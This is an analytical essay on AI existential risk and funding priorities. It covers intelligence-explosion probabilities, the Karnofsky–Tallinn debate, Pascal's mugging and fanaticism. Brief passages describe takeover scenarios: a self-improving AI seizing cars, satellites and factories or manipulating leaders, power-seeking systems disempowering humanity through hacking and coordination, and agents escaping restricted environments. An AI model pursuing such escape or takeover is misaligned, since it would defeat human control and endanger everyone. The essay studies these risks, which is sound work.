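Lowering p, the chance of an intelligence explosion, from 100% to 10% removes about four-fifths of the risk, so it matters a great deal whether the inevitability claim is true. Lowering p further to 1% removes less than half of the remaining risk. At that point, most of the risk comes from AI that doesn't undergo an intelligence explosion, and the total can't fall below 3% however small p becomes.

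### Would an explosion be more dangerous?

These results depend on q1 being much larger than q0. Ord gives several reasons to expect this. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or society's ability to respond. A single AI with the wrong goals could corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would leave people no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A developer with a lead of a few months could also pull so far ahead that it dominates everyone else.

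*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the opposite view, that self-improving AI would need huge, specialised computing facilities that take years to build, so society would have time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. This is a good reason to think q0 is lower than q1, but the extra time only helps if people use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if both grow smoothly. If capability rose by 10 points a year and control by 8, the gap would widen by 20 points in ten years. The paper adds that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate.

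q1 also depends on what an explosion would produce. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, distinguishes three levels. AI might become much stronger than today's systems but still work mostly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but still reason in ways people can follow. Or it might think in terms so foreign to us that asking humans for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. If the three levels were equally likely and carried 10%, 30% and 50% chances of catastrophe, q1 would be 30%. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought much about which level is most likely, so any single figure for q1 is very uncertain.

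### From risk to priorities

A large risk isn't necessarily a good thing to work on, because the value of a project also depends on how much of the risk it removes and what it costs.

Suppose that one programme helps only if there is an explosion and another helps only if there isn't. They cost the same, and each removes a tenth of its own risk. The programme for an explosion does more good when

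p × 30% > (1 − p) × 3%

which is true when p is above about 9%. Below that, the other dangers from AI deserve the money first. In general, the break-even value of p is q0 / (q0 + q1), so it depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without an explosion. The table keeps q1 at 30%.

| Chance of catastrophe without an explosion (q0) | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
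| 30% | 50% |

Someone who thinks ordinary AI is almost harmless should therefore favour work on explosions even if p is only 2%, while someone who thinks it is very dangerous might put p at 20% and still work on the other dangers first.

In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Better computer security, for example, would help with or without an explosion. If the general programme also removed a twentieth of the risk from an explosion, the break-even value would rise from 9% to about 17%. If it removed a tenth of both risks, it would be the better choice at every p below 100%. Work aimed only at an explosion is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that general safety work would fail in one.

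### Why certainty does not simply strengthen the case

The risk in the formula is highest when p is 100%, as the inevitability claim holds, but that claim also rules out some of the most useful AI risk work. If an explosion is all but certain once general AI exists, no law, treaty or pause is likely to prevent it after that point. People could still refuse to build general AI. Otherwise they can only prepare beforehand, which means lowering q1. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the reason for preparing early: a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the problem of controlling AI.

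If an explosion is possible but not inevitable, people can also work on lowering p. Suppose p is 50% and a set of rules cuts it to 25%. If q1 and q0 stay the same, the total risk falls from 16.5% to 9.75%. Researchers would have to cut q1 from 30% to 16.5% to achieve the same reduction through preparation alone. Ord says such rules could include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on how fast capabilities rise, pauses at set levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

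A delay would give researchers more time to prepare for an intelligence explosion, even if one were inevitable. If an explosion is only possible, people might also use that time to find a way to avoid it.

Monitoring is more useful when p is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a funder can afford only one of the two programmes, each of which removes a tenth of the risk it targets. The average p is 10%, so without more information the funder should choose the explosion programme, which removes 0.3 percentage points of risk on average. If monitoring revealed the true p first, the funder could choose the general programme at 1% and the explosion programme at 19%, raising the average reduction to about 0.43 points. Someone already certain that p was 100% would learn nothing useful about p from monitoring, but it could still show when the explosion was likely to start.

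Conitzer's account of an October 2026 meeting organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI shows how hard it is to agree on rules for starting recursive self-improvement. His group had to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed so much because they were imagining different outcomes. Yet the exercise made sense only because they thought people could still choose whether to start.

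Believing that an intelligence explosion is inevitable could make one more likely. Some people at the meeting compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started an explosion but each party gains by starting one. Others disputed the comparison, but if it is even partly right, a company or government that expects someone else to start anyway has less reason to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival.

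### Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011

Even a high p doesn't show that a particular project would help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this problem in a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, which they later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky doubted that the Singularity Institute's work on friendly AI would matter unless there was a "hard takeoff", meaning that a super-powerful machine appeared practically overnight.

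Tallinn gave double-digit odds both to a hard takeoff this century and to humanity dying in an AI disaster. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where trying something too early is better than doing nothing, and to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people expected that trying to defuse it would set it off.

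Karnofsky expected people working with narrow AI, which is very good at only some tasks, to make the institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived. For example, a specialised "philosopher AI" could quickly surpass everything the institute had written. He concluded that producing knowledge useful only in the very distant future was probably a waste of time. Tallinn agreed that people using narrow AI could make the institute's work obsolete, but thought nobody should rely on this without a very plausible account of how it would happen.

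They spent most of their emails on a system that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". It would predict the result of each possible action, score the results against the user's wishes and report the best action. Like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car, it would only give advice. Karnofsky thought it would be enormously dangerous, because its owner could ask for superweapons and take over the world. But he didn't think research on friendly AI would help, because a greedy owner wouldn't use it and a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people wouldn't need it.

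Karnofsky also doubted that such a system could easily improve itself. He argued that evolution had developed the human method of prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that even a much more intelligent machine might need similar experiments to improve on it. Tallinn answered that evolution had worked under severe constraints and had selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, so a machine would probably find many easy improvements. He also thought the system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a short program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried that action out.

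On 24 June Tallinn tried to express Karnofsky's position as a probability. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that, barring a disaster, the first general AI would be an adviser of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AI. Tallinn put the chance of all this below 10% simply because so many things had to be true, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete, and another strong possibility was that "We just have the whole framework wrong".

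Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed less about the size of the danger than about how much of it the institute's work could remove. Karnofsky did not think it unreasonable of Tallinn to estimate at least a 10% chance of general AI within two decades. Even proof that an intelligence explosion was inevitable would not have answered his main objection, because work that becomes obsolete before anyone uses it removes none of the risk. Later events partly support both men. AI agents now carry out research on supervising other AI systems, much as Karnofsky expected future tools to do. But companies also let these agents take actions on computers on their own, which is closer to Tallinn's picture than to a system that only gives advice.

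### Chappell's argument from uncertainty

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to make the case with as few assumptions as possible:

- Superintelligence is only a matter of time, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
- The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
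- Even if AI advances slowly, humanity could gradually lose its power.
- People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control over their future.

He concludes that AI risk urgently needs more investigation and some precautions, without specifying them. "Only a matter of time" covers any route to superintelligence and sets no deadline, although it sounds like the inevitability claim. His conclusion depends only on the 1% chance of superintelligence, which is not the chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe followed 30% of the time, the risk would be 0.3%. People disagree about whether to act on chances that small.

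A commenter called fergusq raised two kinds of objection, one of them about probability. He argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in a typical decade is far below 1%, and that current language models lack abilities that general AI would need, such as working out what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. Chappell replied that a decade of surprising progress in AI isn't typical, and that "will happen" is very different from "has a credible chance of happening". Fergusq then pointed out that the excitement over Charles Babbage's computer designs in the 1840s came a century before the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell answered that people at the time could reasonably have expected more progress than usual while being 99% sure that they would soon meet an obstacle.

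fergusq's other objection would stand even if the chance were 1%. He judges causes by their importance, how much others neglect them and how much can be done about them. He thinks AI risk isn't neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously. He also thinks little can be done, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to answer.

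This is the more important objection because, like Karnofsky's, it would apply even if p were 100%. But fergusq overstates it. Researchers can already study how AI agents escape from restricted environments, and their findings may apply to more capable systems built in similar ways. We also can't tell from total spending what more money could achieve, since current funds may be going to the wrong projects. Chappell's argument justifies investigating the risk, but someone asking for a large budget also has to show that the money would reduce it.

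### Thorstad's and Salib's conclusions

Thorstad argues that lower confidence in an intelligence explosion weakens the best-known argument for existential risk from AI, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In that argument, one project gains so much power so quickly that nobody can stop it. Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for the risk without an explosion, but thinks that they have more to prove:

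- If AI improves slowly, rivals can catch up and governments can react, so it is harder to see how one system would take control.
- If AI is less powerful, it is harder to see how it could destroy humanity. Even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short, so it isn't enough to show that AI could cause a financial disaster or misfire weapons.
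- If the danger is far away, there is less reason to act now. Safety methods for the rule-based AI of earlier decades might be useless for today's systems, and later generations may know more and have more money.

Thorstad's first two points are as strong as when he published them in 2024. The third has become weaker, because some forecasters now expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. If they are right, the first general AI may be similar enough to today's systems for safety work on today's systems to be useful.

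Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the possible benefits of AI. Some people want AI companies to promise now that they will share any enormous profits. He thinks this proposal is still important but becomes less urgent if AI develops more slowly.

Salib argues that AIs would often refuse to improve themselves, and concludes that regulators should focus more on other dangers. These include AI that hacks computers, deceives people or controls weapons, and people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks even AI short of superintelligence could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

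Salib and Thorstad both argue for a lower p, but they disagree about q0. Salib thinks q0 is high enough to justify careful regulation, so he would move effort from one kind of AI risk to another. Thorstad isn't convinced that q0 is high, so his argument also gives donors a reason to fund causes other than AI. He notes that belief in an intelligence explosion helped draw charitable giving away from global health and development.

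Salib predicts a plateau near human level, which would make alignment research especially valuable, even though that research would mainly prepare for systems above that level. He warns that people could waste this opportunity by building superhuman AI themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs work together freely. A plateau would therefore make it more important to regulate what developers do. Cutting work on the risk of an intelligence explosion just because AIs might refuse to start one would also be risky, since developers could get around a refusal.

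### Does the case need self-improvement at all?

Salib, Yudkowsky and Soares all point out that people could build superintelligence without an explosion. *The Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI progress doesn't stop at human level and that general AI is "likely to quickly result" in superintelligence. In the discussion of the essay, one participant asks whether the conclusion would change if people first had three years to work with near-human AI. If not, q0 is almost as high as q1 and the value of p hardly matters. If q0 and q1 are both 30%, the risk is 30% whether p is 1% or 100%, and self-improvement would affect only the timing of a catastrophe.

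AI could be dangerous even if it stopped improving only a little above human level. The 2010 LessWrong post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* described several ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen: humanity might destroy itself first, computer hardware might reach a physical limit, or there might be no more efficient way to write the software. But the post argued that a "miniature FOOM" could still be enough to take over the world.

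The post gives a rough illustration in which current supercomputers perform 10^20 operations per second and a self-improving AI reaches a hard limit at 10^25. The AI would have 100,000 times the computing power of those supercomputers, though far less than the hypothetical 10^36 the post used for Yudkowsky's most ambitious plan for a friendly AI. Such a system might take over cars, satellites and factories through their electronic connections, or manipulate political leaders. Better computer security might stop some of this. Several such systems might also keep one another in check, though according to the post, the first to pull ahead would probably grow faster than its rivals.

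As a remedy, the post proposed a "shield AI" that would keep the world roughly as it was and destroy any AI that was growing too powerful too quickly. The post admitted that people might never be able to switch off the shield AI if it came close to the upper limit on what AI can do, which would leave them with another AI they couldn't control.

According to Thorstad, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument that relies on more ordinary AI abilities. In Carlsmith's 2021 paper, power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070 without the almost magical abilities that Bostrom gave them. They could use hacking, money, coordination with one another, influence over people and access to weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't argue at length that these abilities would be enough.

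This objection has some force. Conitzer considers it undeniable that today's AI threatens computer security, so one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list already exists to some degree. But breaking into computers falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, and an AI without an overwhelming advantage would have to succeed while people tried to stop it.

Slower self-improvement could also be dangerous because of how people use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that fully automated AI research could put one developer or country far ahead of its rivals even if progress were never explosive. The leader might then use AI to dominate everyone else, as Karnofsky feared the owner of his "Google Maps AGI" would. Aligning the AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent this and might make it easier. Reducing this danger would require limits on what any one owner can do with such a system.

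## Can a small probability carry the case?

Some supporters of AI risk work argue that even a tiny chance of disaster makes the work a priority because the stakes are so high. They multiply the chance by the number of people who could die. But a funder also has to know what the alternatives are, how far to trust the estimates, and whether the proposed work would change the outcome.

### An argument over 0.1%

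A commenter on *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, Kruel's request for numbers, imagined an AI project with a 99.9% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive. The commenter considered that risk morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain.

Another commenter used the same calculation to argue the opposite. If starting the AI also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, it would save 13 million lives in expectation and end 6.5 million, so not starting it would be the crime. The reply was that this doesn't hold if some extra work could improve the odds.

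The rejoinder is right, because the first two calculations compare only starting now with never starting. Suppose a year of safety work would halve the chance of killing everyone and leave the 0.2% unchanged. Waiting would then save a net 9.75 million lives in expectation, compared with 6.5 million for starting at once. But if the year also brought a 0.06% chance of extinction from something the AI would have prevented, the figure for waiting would fall to about 5.9 million, and starting at once would be better. As another participant said, if every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction, people can only pick the one with the lowest risk.

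### Three probabilities

The risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the probability that it ends in catastrophe. In the earlier illustration, these were 10% and 30%, which makes the risk 3%. A funder also needs the probability that additional work, such as a $1 million project, would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. This can be tiny even when the risk is large. The table shows what a $1 million project would achieve, assuming the 3% risk and a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

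| Share of the risk that the project removes | Chance that it averts a catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1 million | 24,000 | $42 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 in 100 million | 240 | $4,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 in 10 billion | 2.4 | $420,000 |

For comparison, Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) cites a 2019 estimate that a charity distributing bednets against malaria prevented one young child's death for every $3,710. By that standard, the project is a bargain in the first row of the table and a poor use of money in the last, though the risk is 3% in every row.

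Published estimates of the third probability differ even more. Anna Salamon once estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar in expectation, according to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong post. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. With 8 billion people alive, that lower bound comes to $12,500 per life, 100,000 times Salamon's cost. Her rate can only have applied to the first small sums, since at eight lives per dollar $1 billion would save everyone on Earth for certain. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, bednets are a better use of money unless future generations are counted too.

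### Ordinary precautions

People often take precautions against risks of 1% or less, and they are usually right to. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1% chance of burning down, the expected loss is $3,000, and a $100 alarm that halves the chance is well worth buying. An alarm that cut the chance by only a hundredth would save $30 and be a waste of money. (The figures are illustrative.)

People also ignore small risks that they should take seriously, so a feeling that a 1% risk is too small to bother with is unreliable. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

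Greaves and MacAskill compare AI risk with much smaller dangers. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but denies that it justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. That objection is fair, because helmets are cheap and researchers can count how many lives they save.

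### Is a positive expected effect enough?

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. A commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how any charity for people alive today could match one that reduced the risk of extinction by even a fairly small amount. Ian Turner answered that none could, but only if donors could be confident that the work was effective, since a charity trying to prevent the end of life might cause it. Crowley replied that donors don't need to be confident, but only to believe that the expected change in risk is downward and "non-negligible".

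Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's claim taken literally, but thought it fell far short of showing that such charities are the best ones to support. He counted an effect as non-negligible only if it did more good than everyday charity and was large enough that acting on it would not mean falling for a "Pascal's mugging", a deal with a tiny chance of a huge payoff. It bothered him that most of the arguments he had heard would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it.

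The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities by comparing work on extinction risk to voting. In some swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but voting can still be reasonable because so much depends on the result. He thought a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, an expected reduction of 1 in a billion, could also be worth paying for.

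Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he had no sense of how likely the institute was to succeed, and could not comfortably put the chance above any threshold. Beckstead thought people could often set a floor even without an exact figure. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in 30 years, for example, but he was sure the chance was at least 1 in 1,000.

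Beckstead's method works better for setting a floor on the chance of an AI catastrophe than on the effect of one charity's work. Several independent reasons support putting the chance of catastrophe above some low floor. A floor for the charity's effect is harder to defend because there is no record of averted extinctions from which to estimate it, whereas people can estimate the power of a vote from past elections and polls.

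### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if the chance that he is telling the truth is only 1 in 10^100, the expected number of deaths is unimaginably large.

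A few words can describe a huge number. Under one standard way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely as its shortest description gets longer. The stranger can threaten vastly more people by adding only a few words, so the number of lives grows much faster than the probability shrinks. One commenter objected that refusing to pay is just as likely to save lives as to cause deaths. But the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, because even a tiny difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 would determine whether to pay.

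Yudkowsky did not conclude that anyone should pay. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI that strictly followed expected value would not have these doubts.

In 2009, Bostrom presented the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected-utility calculations. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), the mugger makes a new argument based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

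Most arguments for working to reduce AI risk are not Pascal's muggings. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the term applies only when the probability is very small and the stakes are very high, but people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. Neither a 3% nor a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is small in this sense. But someone who says that any chance of success, however small, would justify a donation is making the mugger's argument.

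### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view behind the mugging. As Wilkinson defines it, fanaticism holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain benefit. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

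Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He compares saving one life for certain with a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives, which seems clearly better. Each later option multiplies the chance by 0.999999 and offers vastly more lives, and it also seems better than the one before. After about 13.8 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million. If each option is better than the last, the final one must be better than saving one life for certain.

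To resist this argument, a critic must say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower chance of getting it. Wilkinson admits that many people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism, so he raises other problems with rejecting fanaticism. For example, critics may have to know how well life went in ancient Egypt before they can rank two options that have no effect on it. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, that every theory must be reckless about tiny chances, be too timid to trade a little safety for an enormous gain, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

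Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Someone who always maximises expected utility can be led into gambles that will almost certainly leave them poor and near death, all for a tiny chance of a huge prize. Good and bad luck would average out over an endless series of gambles, but a person has only one life. Wilkinson replies that moral choices are different because so many people make them that their gambles can average out across the world.

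Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that decisions then depend on how people describe the world. If they ignored every risk below 1 in a million, they would act on a 1 in 100,000 risk, but ignore it if they divided it into a hundred scenarios of 1 in 10 million each. They would also disregard how likely each ignored risk was and how much harm it would do.

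People who would ignore very small probabilities disagree about the threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound on the chance that $1 billion of AI spending would avert a catastrophe is at Condorcet's threshold and above the other two. If a million donors gave $1,000 each and shared the effect equally, each donor's chance of averting a catastrophe would be 1 in 100 billion. By Condorcet's or Borel's threshold, each donor should ignore that chance, even though the programme as a whole passes Borel's. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme, since otherwise almost any large joint effort would look pointless to the people taking part.

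### Karnofsky's discount for weak evidence

Karnofsky gave a different reason for resisting such calculations in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Three reviews are weak evidence, so it is safer to assume the second restaurant's true quality is closer to average. Karnofsky argued that donors should treat estimates of a charity's effect the same way, and should discount rough estimates much more than people usually do.

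In his model, a donor begins with a prior, which is a view of how much good actions usually do. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate then puts the value of some action at 10. If the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the donor should expect a value of 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the expected value is only about 0.1. For a claim of size X whose error is equally large, it is

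X / (X² + 1)

so a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. The more extravagant the mugger's promise, the less it counts.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives a simpler example. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", and there are three possibilities:

| Value of metawidgets | Probability before the analysis | Probability after the analysis reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
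| 0 | 49.99% | 49.98% |
| 1 | 50% | 49.99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The analysis is right half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. A report of 100 is therefore four times as likely when the true value is 100 as when it isn't. Such a report raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54, because 100 was initially so improbable. If the initial probability of 100 had been 1%, with the increase taken from the probability of 0, the same report would have raised the expected value to about 4.4.

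The post's main objection is that Karnofsky's result depends on priors as extreme as the first one, a bell curve that makes a value of 10 about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. Yet vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, which a bell curve would treat as nearly impossible. If very large benefits are only moderately rare, good evidence can still establish them. Another concern in the post is discounting twice, since whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it to allow for the rarity of large effects.

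One of the post's examples is the search for asteroids. The chance that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth in a given century is about 1 in a million, and astronomers spent roughly $100 million to rule out an imminent impact. With 10 billion people at risk, the post puts the cost at about $10,000 per life. The probability was tiny, but craters and telescope observations provided good evidence for it.

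In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but thought bell curves were the wrong distribution for cases like the mugging. Karnofsky could not say what the right prior for charities was, and preferred to rely openly on intuition rather than use a formula that left out most of what he knew. The replies show that discounting rough estimates need not defeat the case for AI risk work. But Karnofsky was right that higher stakes can't make up for a poor estimate of what the work achieves. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reasons to round very small probabilities down to zero.

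### When does "non-negligible" need a number?

A few people can study a risk without agreeing on its exact size, because their time costs little. When a project competes with others for money, its supporters have to estimate the probability, not just call it "non-negligible". To match bednets at $3,710 per life saved, a $1 million project has to save about 270 lives in expectation. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it must lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 30 million.

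If we count future generations and value humanity's future at a thousand times as much as everyone now alive, a smaller reduction in risk, about 1 in 30 billion, is enough. But the argument then also depends on how likely that future is. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to people who give an unsupported claim a 1% chance and then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, and he offers one in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, since they can't all be true. Each doubtful assumption also lowers the overall probability, so a case that needed five independent claims with a 1% chance each would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right.

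Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticises, replied that his 1% was only an illustration. His logical point was that a claim can be unproven, or even probably false, without its probability being negligible. Both are right. A claim may deserve a 1% probability even if the argument for it is inconclusive, but anyone who wants to spend money because of that 1% has to justify the figure.

### If nobody knows which way the work pushes

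Turner's worry about making things worse is a more serious problem than a low chance of success. Safety research might help companies build dangerous AI sooner, and a company that joins the race to make it safer might speed it up. Delay could also do harm. Kruel asked whether too much caution might be an existential risk, if a natural disaster struck before people had the technology to survive it.

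Suppose a project will either raise or lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a million, a difference of 8,000 expected lives.

| Chance that the project lowers the risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 |
| 60% | 1,600 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | −800 |

At 50% the project is worth nothing, and raising the stakes doesn't change that, because a thousand times zero is zero. Below 50%, higher stakes make it worse. Crowley was right that donors don't need to be certain the work will help, but they need some reason to think it is more likely to help than to harm, or that it is likely to do more good than it could do harm.

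Not knowing whether a project would raise or lower the risk is also different from knowing that the chances are equal, because people can try to find out. If a study could show beforehand which the 50% project would do, a funder could choose to go ahead only if it would lower the risk. The expected gain would then be 4,000 lives instead of zero, before subtracting the cost of the study.
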